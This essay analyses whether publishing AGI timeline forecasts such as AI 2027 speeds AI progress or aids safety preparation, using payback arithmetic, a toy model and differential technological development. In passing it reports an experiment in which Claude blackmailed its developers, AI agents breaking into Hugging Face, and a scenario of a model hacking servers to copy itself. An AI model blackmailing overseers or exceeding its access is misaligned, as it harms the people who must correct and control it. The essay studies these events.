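In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note saying that its writers didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. According to the note, 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and their medians were somewhat later. Marcus took the revised forecasts as an admission that the whole idea had been a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry and felt misled.

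The AI 2027 team's explanation is true. When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that others on the team expected the key events in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case.

The most likely year in a forecast can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 12% for 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029. If the forecaster puts 2027 in the title, the title has an 80% chance of being wrong, even if all the probabilities are reasonable.

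Readers will remember the title, though, and the team could have chosen a different one. Alexander says they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been "annoying". Annoyance seems a poor reason to risk confusing the people they most wanted to warn. An official who prepares for 2027 and sees nothing happen may pay less attention to a better forecast for 2031.

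It is harder to say how much credibility the team lost. Krishnan, who has called the idea of imminent AGI harmful, was probably never likely to support the team. Marcus had criticised the scenario when it came out, and he declared it wrong before 2027 had begun. Preparation can also outlast the forecast that prompted it. If a government sets up a testing institute because of a forecast that was too early, the institute will still be there when the predicted AI does arrive, unless disappointment with the forecast leads someone to close it first.

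### Forecasts, tests and incidents

American lawmakers had started to worry openly about AGI by mid-2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a planned AGI Safety Act. The bill would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Another member, Seth Moulton, suggested an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

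This happened less than three months after *AI 2027* came out, but none of the remarks that Transformer quotes mention it. Members responded to a witness who testified about superintelligence, and one cited an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers. Another member asked about the risks of automating AI research, which is the central idea of *AI 2027*, so the scenario may have had an indirect influence. The blackmail experiment fits Christiano's argument better than a forecast does, because it was a published result about a specific system that an outsider could understand in a sentence.

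The hearing also fell well short of a policy change. At the time, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which technology companies were lobbying for. The Senate rejected the ban a few days later, but concern about AGI was only one of many objections.

Incidents may matter more than tests or forecasts. OpenAI's researchers were already spending more time on safety in early 2026, but the increase sped up after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. In 2023, Christiano expected information about capabilities to be an extremely important influence on policy unless there were major "warning shots", such as an AI system taking over a data centre. A break-in by AI agents comes close to his example, and people who have seen one no longer need a forecast to know that it could happen.

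An earlier forecast can still affect how people interpret an incident. Someone who has never thought about AGI may see the break-in as an ordinary security failure that a software update will fix. A reader of *AI 2027*, in which a company's safety team discovers that its model could hack into servers and copy itself, may see it as an early sign of something much worse. This could be one of the more important effects of publishing forecasts, but it would be very hard to measure, because people would seem to be responding only to the incident.

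Arguments for slowing AI down also don't depend on a precise date. Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because of what could go wrong in a race, whenever it ends. Elmore recommends a pause partly because it makes sense under many timelines, including ones in which AI develops faster than expected. A date is more useful for deciding how soon to act. A legislator who accepts that AGI could be catastrophic but expects it in 2060 can easily justify leaving the problem to his successors.

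## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Speeding up AI this year doesn't necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount. Suppose a forecast attracts extra money, and models that would have come out in June 2027 come out in December 2026 instead. Some of the money will have paid for improvements that other developers would soon have made anyway, and the next improvements may be harder to make. If AGI then arrives only three months early, slower progress later has cancelled half of the six-month gain. The share cancelled is the *payback*, which is 0.5 here.

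The timing of the later slowdown also matters. If people work harder on safety as the danger becomes more obvious, they will do more safety work in a month just before AGI than in a month today. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, lists the idea that faster progress now means slower progress later among the arguments people give against slowing AI down.

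### Where the time comes from

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano made the fullest case that faster progress now means slower progress later. If AI companies bought every available AI chip today, he writes, they could train bigger models next year. The next increase would take longer because the manufacturer, TSMC, would have to make more chips. The one after that would take longer still because it would require new chip factories. Power plants and trained researchers also take years to add.

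The opposite situation is an *overhang*, room for quick progress that builds up when people leave cheap improvements unmade. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and good agent design mattered a lot, a small investment later could produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. Christiano thought that developing agents early would make the jump smaller. He also liked agents because people can read and check the steps they take.

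The time gained from extra money is lost later because, without that money, a larger and richer field would have made the same improvements later but faster. Using up the easy improvements doesn't cause this loss by itself, since developers would otherwise have run out of them a little later and slowed down just as much.

Suppose extra spending in 2026 produces an improvement that the rest of the field would have needed ten days to make. By 2030, more chips, staff and money have doubled the field's speed, as they would have without the extra spending. The field could then have made the same improvement in five days, so AGI arrives five days early instead of ten, and the payback is 0.5. If the field's speed had stayed the same, AGI would arrive ten days early, and the payback would be zero.

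### The break-even rule

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days when he was writing, and often much more, because researchers will then be able to study failures in systems much closer to the ones they worry about, and more of them will be doing so. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

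Call the payback p, and let v be the value of a later day measured in present days. Speeding up AI by one day costs one present day and returns p later days, which are worth p × v present days:

net benefit = p × v − 1

The acceleration breaks even when p × v = 1. The table gives the net benefit, in present days, for each day of acceleration.

| Payback | A later day is worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
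|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Under Christiano's central guesses, acceleration exactly breaks even. He said he was ambivalent about whether more investment is good or bad, but leaned towards thinking it harmful, though much less harmful than people might expect. If each day gained now slowed later progress by only 0.2 days, a later day would have to be worth five present days for acceleration to break even. If there were no later slowdown, acceleration would do harm however valuable later time is.

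The value of later time is as uncertain as the later slowdown itself. Christiano notes that useful policy research has grown and improved as AI has become more capable, so he doubts the objection that it comes mostly from altruists who would do about the same amount whether or not AI seemed dangerous yet. AI systems will also do much of the later research. That makes each later day more productive for safety, but it also helps the people building AI, so lost time becomes harder to get back. He thinks these two effects cancel out. The rule also assumes that people will use the extra time well, which a company with a rival close behind may not do.

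Christiano is more confident about accelerating AI in the past. He imagines humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and more computers, though worse ones. Developers would have found it very hard to keep raising their spending from there, so further progress would have been slower and easier to regulate, which he thinks would have reduced the risk. By 2023 he thought acceleration was harmful on balance, partly because society was now working much harder to adapt to the AI it already had.

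### Why hardware is different

Christiano argues that the average payback across the whole field is zero, because if someone moved everything forward by one day, including chips, software, hiring and budgets, AGI would arrive exactly one day early. He thinks that software and spending specific to machine learning have a positive payback, while better and more plentiful computing hardware has a payback well below zero.

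A negative payback means that AGI moves forward by more than the initial gain. Suppose software and hardware each contribute half of a one-day gain, and software has a payback of 0.5. Software then brings AGI forward by a quarter of a day, so for AGI to arrive a full day earlier, hardware must bring it forward by three-quarters of a day. That is 1.5 times hardware's initial half-day, so its payback is −0.5. If a later day is worth two present days, each day gained through hardware is equivalent to losing two present days.

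Much of the money that AI attracts goes into data centres, which makes it less likely that slower progress later will cancel out the effect of a forecast. A company that outbids its rivals for existing chips changes little beyond the next year or two. But if its order persuades a manufacturer to build a factory sooner, the factory will add to the supply of chips for years.

### The 2023 exchange

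The AI safety company Conjecture had made the opposing case in February 2023, in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, which criticised earlier writing by Christiano. Conjecture argued that progress compounds, so a small step now could bring dangerous AI much closer. In the comments, a defender of this view gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion in extra investment, which then grows by 20% a year and reaches about $12.4 billion after ten years.

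The time gained can stay the same despite that growth. If the field starts with $10 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra $2 billion puts it one year ahead of schedule. Ten years later the field has $74.3 billion instead of $61.9 billion, and it is still exactly one year ahead. Critics in the discussion argued that if capabilities grow exponentially, a discovery brings every later milestone forward only by the time everyone else would have needed to make the same progress. The same is true of other growth curves, as long as the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. Later slowdown then cancels none of the time gained, which is worse than Christiano's guess but much better than Conjecture feared.

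An early speedup grows over time only if it attracts money or people that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Conjecture thought chain of thought had done this by making models more useful and impressive, which brought more investment into AI. A commenter replied that researchers at the laboratories had already discussed the technique many times, and that its slow spread had almost no effect on timelines. Christiano later wrote that he had seen people assert that momentum makes later progress faster, but had not seen them lay out the argument. He thought both theory and the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite.

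Conjecture also argued that the field's path was not fixed in advance. In its view, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn attention to making language models larger, and without them researchers might have pursued quite different designs, such as systems that divide a problem among several small neural networks. This is a serious objection to the idea that faster progress now means slower progress later, which assumes that somebody would have made roughly the same improvements later anyway. If early investment determined the path, a later slowdown might not make up for the time lost.

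Another commenter warned that greater awareness of AI risk had arguably backfired before, when people who became interested in the problem went on to build AI faster. The commenter named no cases, but OpenAI could be one, since Altman said Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical role in the decision to start it.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about overhangs. One of Conjecture's supporters thought that if an overhang were the only thing holding back AGI, people should obviously leave it alone. Christiano considered a similar case, in which existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design. He wanted people to notice this early, so that they could benefit from relatively safe models and slow the development of more powerful ones. His plan depends on people slowing down once they notice, and Conjecture's supporter expected that they wouldn't.

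The same supporter said that closing an overhang would clearly be good if it was almost certain to be closed eventually anyway, and if closing it early didn't lead to more investment or new ideas afterwards. A forecast that attracts investors could easily fail the second condition, because the better models they pay for may attract more investors.

The two sides nevertheless largely agreed that by 2023 faster progress was harmful. One defender of the view that faster progress now means slower progress later estimated that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI forward by about six months, but thought that faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, released in 2020. Conjecture put the switch at about GPT-2, released a year earlier. They still disagreed about how much harm further acceleration would do.

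### Evidence from other technologies

A researcher at AI Impacts reported that the group had compared two simple models of how technologies improve. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, so an unusually large advance is followed by a slow period until the trend catches up. In the other, advances of random size come at random times, and a large one leaves the field permanently ahead. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. This favours the second model, in which faster progress now doesn't slow progress later.

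The researcher described the work as unpublished and very preliminary, with a small, probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were exponential, so the result might not hold for a technology nearing its limits. The group didn't test a third model, in which inventors draw on a limited stock of possible advances, though the researcher thought it closer to reality. The researcher's best guess was still that Christiano's side was right and faster progress now leads to slower progress later.

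AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers whether slower progress now could mean faster progress later. If a ban stopped AI development for five years while chips kept improving, developers might catch up very quickly once it ended. The post reports a search through several hundred graphs for a technology that stalled because of an outside event and then quickly returned to its old trend. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war and rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and cars using them then broke the record repeatedly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend.

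If stalled technologies rarely catch up, we might also expect accelerated ones to keep most of their lead. But withholding a forecast differs from a ban in ways that weaken the comparison. Governments seldom lift bans completely, and bans drive investors and students into other fields, which withholding a forecast doesn't do. One explanation in the AI Impacts post does apply to both. Chipmakers improve AI chips because AI companies buy them, so less investment in AI today would also mean fewer and worse chips later, making it harder to catch up.

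### Progress since 2024

AI progress has sped up, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, whereas we might have expected it to slow down by now if the spending boom of the early 2020s had merely brought forward progress from later years. Epoch's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score, on a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Two separate straight lines fit those three better than the other curves tested.

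The change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Laboratories were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The jump could therefore have come from developers using up an overhang once they paid attention to a neglected method. Its size is uncertain because Epoch's estimates for pre-2023 models are unreliable. *General capability* also compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain doesn't mean the same thing at every level.

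Even if the numbers are right, they are compatible with very different amounts of later slowdown. Suppose extra investment in 2023 put AI one month ahead, at a time when the index was rising by 8 points a year. That month was worth two-thirds of a point. If the faster pace was going to start in April 2024 regardless, the field would then gain two-thirds of a point in 16 days, so later models would arrive only 16 days early. But the investment may also have helped developers discover reasoning models sooner.

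| Start of the faster pace | How early later models arrive | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, with or without the investment | 16 days | 0.47 |
| One month sooner because of the investment | 1 month | 0 |
| Three months sooner because of the investment | 1.9 months | −0.93 |

The first row is close to Christiano's guess, and the last is close to what Conjecture feared. We can't tell from Epoch's data which row is right, because the data cover only what happened after investors spent the money.

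Shortages of memory chips or electricity are equally hard to interpret. Christiano's argument relies on limits of this kind, but a shortage also raises prices and gives suppliers a reason to expand. To work out how much a past speedup slows later progress, we would need to know how much suppliers would have built if AI companies had ordered less in earlier years.

Any such limits may not take effect soon, at least at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no sign of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at the company over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during its investigation.

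### AI that speeds up AI research

The later slowdown could be smaller if AI does more of the research. Human researchers take years to train, but a better AI model can start helping to build its successor as soon as it is ready. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

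METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. According to Infobae, METR warns that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up. The website Globaia reports that including other companies' models lowers the measured speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at around 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

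It is also unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. According to Globaia's summary of calculations by the *AI 2027* team, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace stays at double, or four to five years' worth if there is a loop. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

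In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying pace, but he thinks its unreleased models rule this out. Globaia cites three writers who disagree. They think a single jump fits METR's data equally well, and they suggest that one unusually large training run may have caused it.

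A feedback loop would not necessarily make an early lead grow. As with the $10 billion field, a company that gets a month ahead stays a month ahead if its speed depends only on how good its models are. But with a loop, progress would depend less on chip factories, universities and other things that grow on their own schedule, so it would slow less later and more of the lead would last. The lead would grow if early success also attracted more investment.

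METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, which is a reasonable way to detect a speed-up. Measuring whether a later slowdown offsets that speed-up would require comparing Anthropic with a hypothetical version of the company that had raised less money in 2023. That company might have built its AI research assistants a year later and never caught up, or it might have copied them from a competitor within weeks.

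## How the two responses combine

A forecast can lead a company to buy more chips and a foundation to fund more safety research in the same month. To find out whether publishing it did harm, we have to combine the two responses. People who think publishing does harm usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A published forecast convinces people that powerful AI is nearer than they thought.
2. Capability actors and safety actors both change what they do because of it.
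3. Capability actors increase their effort by a larger proportion.
4. AI therefore arrives sooner.
5. The world is therefore less prepared when it arrives.
6. Publishing the forecast therefore does harm.

The first three steps are claims about how people behave. Step 1 fails for readers who already expected AI by the forecast date. The evidence for step 3 is thin. Some investors cite forecasts and some officials read them, but nobody has measured how much either group changed its behaviour as a result.

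Whether a forecast speeds up AI development doesn't depend on whether companies or safety actors respond more strongly to it. If companies work harder and nobody slows them down, AI arrives sooner even if safety actors respond ten times as strongly. But if the forecast also leads to strict regulation, AI could arrive later despite a large response from the companies.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because preparation depends on what safety actors get done each year as well as on how many years they have. Step 6 also assumes that better preparation would have lowered the risk. It leaves out any benefit of having AI sooner, which matters to people like Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla.

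Step 3 concerns proportional growth rather than dollar amounts. Suppose companies spend $500 billion a year on AI and safety actors spend $1 billion (both figures are invented). If a forecast brings in another $50 billion for the companies and $100 million for safety, the companies get 500 times as much new money, but the response is symmetric because both budgets grow by 10%.

### A simple model

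The following model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose AI would arrive in T years without the forecast, and safety actors complete one unit of work a year. The forecast raises capability effort by a fraction c and safety effort by a fraction s. Then:

years to arrival = T / [(1 + c)^a × (1 − d)]

safety work done by then = (1 + s)^b × years to arrival

The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to effort. A 10% increase in safety effort produces 10% more safety work each year if b is 1, but only about 4% more if b is 0.4. The last term, d, is any slowdown that safety actors cause, for example through licensing rules.

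Let T be ten years, a be 0.4, c be 20% and s be 10%, so capability actors respond twice as strongly as safety actors.

| Case | AI arrives after | Safety work by then |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10 years | 10 units |
| b = 1, no slowdown | 9.3 years | 10.2 units |
| b = 0.4, no slowdown | 9.3 years | 9.7 units |
| b = 1, AI slowed by 10% | 10.3 years | 11.4 units |
| b = 0.4, AI slowed by 10% | 10.3 years | 10.7 units |

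The asymmetry is the same in all four cases with a forecast, yet AI can arrive earlier or later, and safety actors can finish more or less work. So a larger capability response is not enough to determine when AI arrives or how much safety work gets done.

A larger safety response doesn't settle them either. Suppose capability effort rises by 10% and safety effort by 20%, but safety work is so hard to speed up that b is 0.1. With no slowdown, AI arrives after 9.6 years and safety actors finish only 9.8 units.

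In general, safety work increases if:

(1 + s)^b > (1 + c)^a × (1 − d)

In the second row of the table, capability effort could rise by 27% before safety work fell below ten units. Slowing AI by 7% would cancel the acceleration.

The model assumes that both groups respond immediately, but investors can usually act faster than foundations or parliaments. If b is 1 and safety actors take three years to respond, they finish 9.9 units instead of 10.2. Any delay longer than about two years and three months turns the gain into a loss.

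Nobody knows the values of a and b. Christiano's point that companies are already running into limits on chips and trained staff suggests that a is low. The safety field is much smaller, so newcomers may find important problems that nobody is working on, which would make b high. But if there are too few experienced researchers to train them, b could be low. The model also leaves out payback and the possibility that companies in a close race will ignore others' safety work.

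### Work that can't be hurried

Adding up units of safety work counts two people working for one year the same as one person working for two. *a note about differential technological development* explains why this could be badly wrong. The post is about research that advances both capabilities and safety, but its argument applies to forecasts too.

In the post's example, making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can split 900 of those, working at the same time on pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is a "death sentence", even if researchers finish the other 900 person-years. In the ten-year example above, a project that needed ten consecutive years would likewise be unfinished when AGI arrived after 9.3 years, even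 if total safety work increased.

How much this matters depends on the kind of research. The post's clearest example of work that many people could share is studying how an AI system's mind works once the system exists. Its example of slow work is finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals.

One reader objected that engineering goes much faster when more people work on it, as in wartime. The reply was that researchers don't yet know how to make a superintelligent AI safe even in principle, so they don't have a well-defined engineering problem to divide up.

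Another reader asked whether the same reasoning applies to building AGI. If the remaining steps towards AGI also have to happen one after another, extra money won't bring it much closer, and the value of *a* in the model is near zero. The reader suspected the post's author thinks few such steps remain. Faster progress since 2024 gives that view some support.

A third reader questioned whether safety researchers need a complete theory before AGI arrives. If AI improves gradually, they might only need methods good enough for the next generation of systems. Those systems could then help them develop methods for the generation after that. Researchers would face a series of smaller deadlines, and a burst of extra work before each one could be very useful. This approach seems more hopeful than the 25-year projects, but it fails if one generation is much more capable than the last.

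### Two versions of the counter-case

People who defend publishing sometimes say that forecasts affect when AI arrives and how prepared we are, but not whether anyone builds it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general claim in 2014, the *technological completion conjecture*. *Differential technological development* describes it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless they effectively stop doing research and development.

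If Bostrom is right, a forecast that attracts investors can't be the reason AI exists. But the exception in his conjecture matters, because a sufficiently alarming forecast might contribute to a lasting ban. Changing only the date AI arrives can also do great harm. A driver going 100 kilometres an hour who brakes half a second late stops 14 metres further on, which could turn a near miss into a fatal crash.

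The other version of the counterargument is that an asymmetric response changes the size of the net effect but does not determine whether it is good or bad. The model supports this, since the same asymmetry can leave the world either more or less prepared.

The asymmetry is still relevant. Suppose we know that safety effort will rise by 10% and that nobody will slow AI down, but we can't tell whether b is 1 or 0.4. If capability effort rises by 5%, safety work increases for either value of b. If it rises by 20%, safety work increases only if b is 1, and if it rises by 30%, safety work falls for either value. Learning that capability actors respond more strongly should therefore make us more worried about publishing, though it doesn't prove that publishing does harm.

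### Christiano's guess

The best-known attempt to weigh the two sides is in Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He makes a "wild guess" that sharing information about AI capabilities does five to ten times as much good as harm. He bases this on separate judgements about the benefits and the costs, and says he isn't presenting a complete or convincing argument.

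Christiano thinks that realistic improvements in people's understanding could reduce the risk from AI by "tens of percent". He can't be more exact because understanding is hard to measure. In 2023 he thought most of the risk over the next few years came from AI taking humanity by surprise. He adds that people with very different views should agree that understanding matters. In Yudkowsky's accounts of how AI could go wrong, for example, people wildly underestimate what it can do, although Christiano expects that Yudkowsky would still oppose sharing the information.

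On the downsides, Christiano cites payback and how little insiders learn from published results. He also points out that recent progress had come mainly from making models larger and more efficient, which doesn't require knowing in detail what they can and can't do.

If better information reduced the risk by 20%, the acceleration would have to increase it by 2% to 4% for the benefit to be five to ten times the harm. If Christiano overestimated the benefit by a factor of three and underestimated the harm by the same factor, the ratio would be between 0.6 and 1.1, so publishing would do about as much harm as good, or more. Errors that large are quite possible because neither quantity has been measured.

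The ratio is probably lower for a measurement published in 2026. Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to become clearer over time, which would leave less for a new measurement to reveal. Companies also now train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, so a good test may give them a better idea of what to train on than it would have in 2023. The ratio was never meant to apply to predicted dates, which are much easier to dispute than test results.

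### Why most causes have to be small

Christiano's most general reason for expecting little acceleration is that AI progress has many causes, including researchers, chips, investment, customers and ideas, and they can't all matter as much as people fear. If ten causes each explained 30% of the variation in the speed of AI progress, together they would explain 300%, so some of those shares must be too high.

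Adding up the separate effects works best for small changes. Suppose 10% more of every input, including money, researchers and chips, would speed up progress by about 10%. Then the effects of increasing each input alone by 10% must add up to roughly 10%, so they can't all be large.

The argument works less well if we imagine removing a cause completely. A company can't build anything without both chips and researchers, so progress can depend entirely on each. Early in a field's history, a single investor or idea might be just as necessary. The argument also shows only that the average cause must have a small effect, and published forecasts could be an exception. A forecast that attracts investors, recruits and customers at once would work through several of the causes on Christiano's list.

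The risk from AI also has many causes, including how hard AI is to control, which companies and countries lead, what governments do, and luck. If having many causes is a reason to think forecasts barely affect speed, it is equally a reason to doubt that better information could reduce the risk by tens of percent. Christiano recognises that this is a high bar, but he thinks understanding AI capabilities is exceptionally important for managing the risk. He may be right, since people can hardly prepare for a danger they don't know about, but the five-to-ten estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

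### When small effects matter

The small effects of many forecasts could add up to a large one. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture warns that if every safety researcher dismissed his own contribution to AI progress as marginal, the contributions would quickly add up. For example, if 20 forecasters each bring AI forward by 18 days, it arrives almost a year early.

In practice the total would probably be smaller, because an investor convinced by the first forecast has little to learn from the twentieth. The benefits of publishing can also add up. If each forecast does slightly more good than harm, 20 of them may do considerably more good than harm, so we can't tell from the accumulation of small effects alone whether forecasters should stop.

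Conjecture also illustrated its argument with a graph on which a line marks the first AI capable of killing everyone. Safety researchers have to solve their problem before progress reaches that line, and the graph shows a small early increase in progress bringing that deadline much closer. A critic pointed out that the supposedly small increase moved progress ahead by a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe, as much as everyone else combined would achieve in that time. The person who drew the graph replied that it was only meant to remind people that effects compound, but the critic seems right that the increase was too large to call small.

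But a deadline can make a small change decisive even without compounding. In the third row of the table, the forecast reduces safety work from 10 units to 9.7. If making AI safe takes 9.5 units, the reduction makes no difference. If it takes 9.8, researchers fail when they would otherwise have succeeded.

Nobody knows how much work is needed, so the change is better treated as a shift in the chance of success. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 20 units. Each unit then adds five percentage points to the chance of success, and the fall to 9.7 units reduces it by about 1.7 points. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction means about 140 million more deaths in expectation. The rise to 10.2 units in the second row would increase the chance of success by 1.1 points, also an enormous benefit. An effect that only shifts the odds can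 therefore still be large enough to decide whether someone should publish.

Forecasts may have more important effects than changing when advanced AI arrives. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* argued that almost everything people do affects AI timelines a little, and that other effects often matter more, such as changes in the attitudes of future AI developers. He was more interested in how long people will have between understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of superintelligence. He guessed that each doubling of this period would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the whole future. On that guess, if the period were two years, adding two or three months would be worth about a tenth as much as doubling it.

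Other readers doubted that this period can be made longer, or that it will exist. One asked why research that makes the period start earlier wouldn't bring superintelligence forward by as much. Another expected people to build superintelligence before they understand how it works. A forecast could avoid the first problem by helping people recognise what existing systems can do without helping anyone improve them. If the second reader is right, an early warning matters more, but it has to persuade people to prepare for a system they don't yet understand.

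### The order in which technologies arrive

Unlike the asymmetric-response argument, which compares how strongly two groups react, the principle of *differential technological development* compares when technologies arrive. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes the principle as holding that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make us safer, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

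*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other fields, starting with climate change, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies to limit the damage from more polluting ones. Some technologies directly reduce the risks of another technology, while others are safer replacements for it. A later paper by the same researchers, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and suggests that it could also help with synthetic biology and AI.

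Even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is true and people will eventually build both a dangerous technology and a defence against it, they are better off building the defence first. The principle therefore doesn't require anyone to prevent the dangerous technology forever.

Suppose a tool for monitoring powerful AI takes 9.5 units of safety work. Without the forecast, researchers finish it six months before AI arrives. With the forecast and no slowdown, AI arrives after 9.3 years. If b is 1, researchers finish the tool after 8.6 years, about eight months before AI. If b is 0.4, they finish it only about two months before AI. If extra effort can't speed up their work at all, they finish it more than two months after AI. The forecast brings AI forward by the same amount in all three cases, but it puts the two technologies in the wrong order only in the last.

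Christiano's argument for AI agents is an example of a safer replacement. He thought that if people reached a given level of capability by improving agents that work through readable steps, they could use weaker underlying models, which would be less likely to deceive their developers. A forecast that drew investment towards such agents might therefore make AI safer even while speeding it up. But he accepted that this advantage might not apply to agents trained as a whole to get results, without people designing the steps. Companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning since 2023, when he made the argument, so it is less reassuring now.

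It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom favours developing surveillance and ways to enhance human intelligence, but grants that dictators could use surveillance and that enhancement could make evil people more effective. AI safety research has the same problem when it makes models more useful and therefore more profitable.

A forecast is even harder to classify, because it can speed up dangerous and protective work at the same time. Bostrom noticed a related difficulty in planning for nanotechnology, where it is harder to decide how best to prepare once we consider how advocating a position at a particular time may influence other people's ideas.

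## How forecasters decide what to publish

Suppose a forecaster concludes that AGI will probably arrive in 2032, because two existing techniques work far better together than other researchers realise. He could publish everything, or publish the date and keep the techniques to himself. He could brief a few officials and laboratory staff in private. He could also publish the date within a warning about the risks, or say how it would change if governments adopted a particular policy. Each option gives capability actors and safety actors different information, so the choice may affect how strongly they respond.

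### Publishing the whole model

Forecasters who publish everything do so to let readers, such as safety funders and officials, judge how far to rely on the forecast. The *AI 2027* team, for example, did this with the timeline model behind its scenario. After a critic found several mistakes in the model, Kokotajlo and a colleague said they had known it was imperfect. They had published it so that people could see where their dates came from, and because they thought even a flawed model gives others something to criticise and build on. They considered it the "least bad" model available.

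The forecasters paid a critic $500 for finding mistakes in their model, and one of them later thought the corrections might move their median date significantly. Another reader still suspected that the model's equations mostly restated what the forecasters already believed, because they had chosen many of its numbers by intuition.

In a January 2026 note, METR shows how much one of these numbers can matter. The team's model includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. There is little data on this number, but changing it can move the forecast date of the first AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. If the team had published only a date, nobody else could have discovered how much the forecast depended on this guess.

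Publishing everything is the wrong choice if the details help developers more than they help anyone else. For example, *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's descriptions of its test tasks gave companies a good idea of what to train their models on. The danger is greater for the forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 because of two techniques, since explaining them would also tell developers how to build AGI.

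### Keeping the reasons private

Some people who worry about AI risk used to avoid explaining in public why they expected AGI soon. One writer reported that someone had discouraged him from even estimating when AI would arrive, saying that a real conversation about the subject would bring AI closer. More people favored sharing the date but withholding the technical reasons, so that safety researchers could plan around the date without developers learning anything they could use.

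One defender of this practice compared it to keeping quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. He also gave a harmless example from around 2014, when he thought that software for altering images would work on music too if someone first turned the songs into pictures of their sound frequencies. The first similar paper he knew of came out in 2018. He thought posting the idea in 2014 might have brought that research forward, but he wasn't sure.

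A critic suggested that forecasters could publish their probabilities, say roughly what share of their reasoning they were withholding, and explain the rest. He thought complete silence had serious costs:

- Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong if nobody checks their reasoning, and may then do less relevant work.
- Each group has to work out the same arguments again and guess whose judgement to trust.
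- People can't easily coordinate around a view that nobody has stated publicly.
- The field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

He added that predictions about how someone will build AGI are usually wrong, and that a wrong idea is unlikely to help developers much. This is a good argument for publishing speculative reasons, but a weaker one when a forecaster has tested his two techniques and knows that they work.

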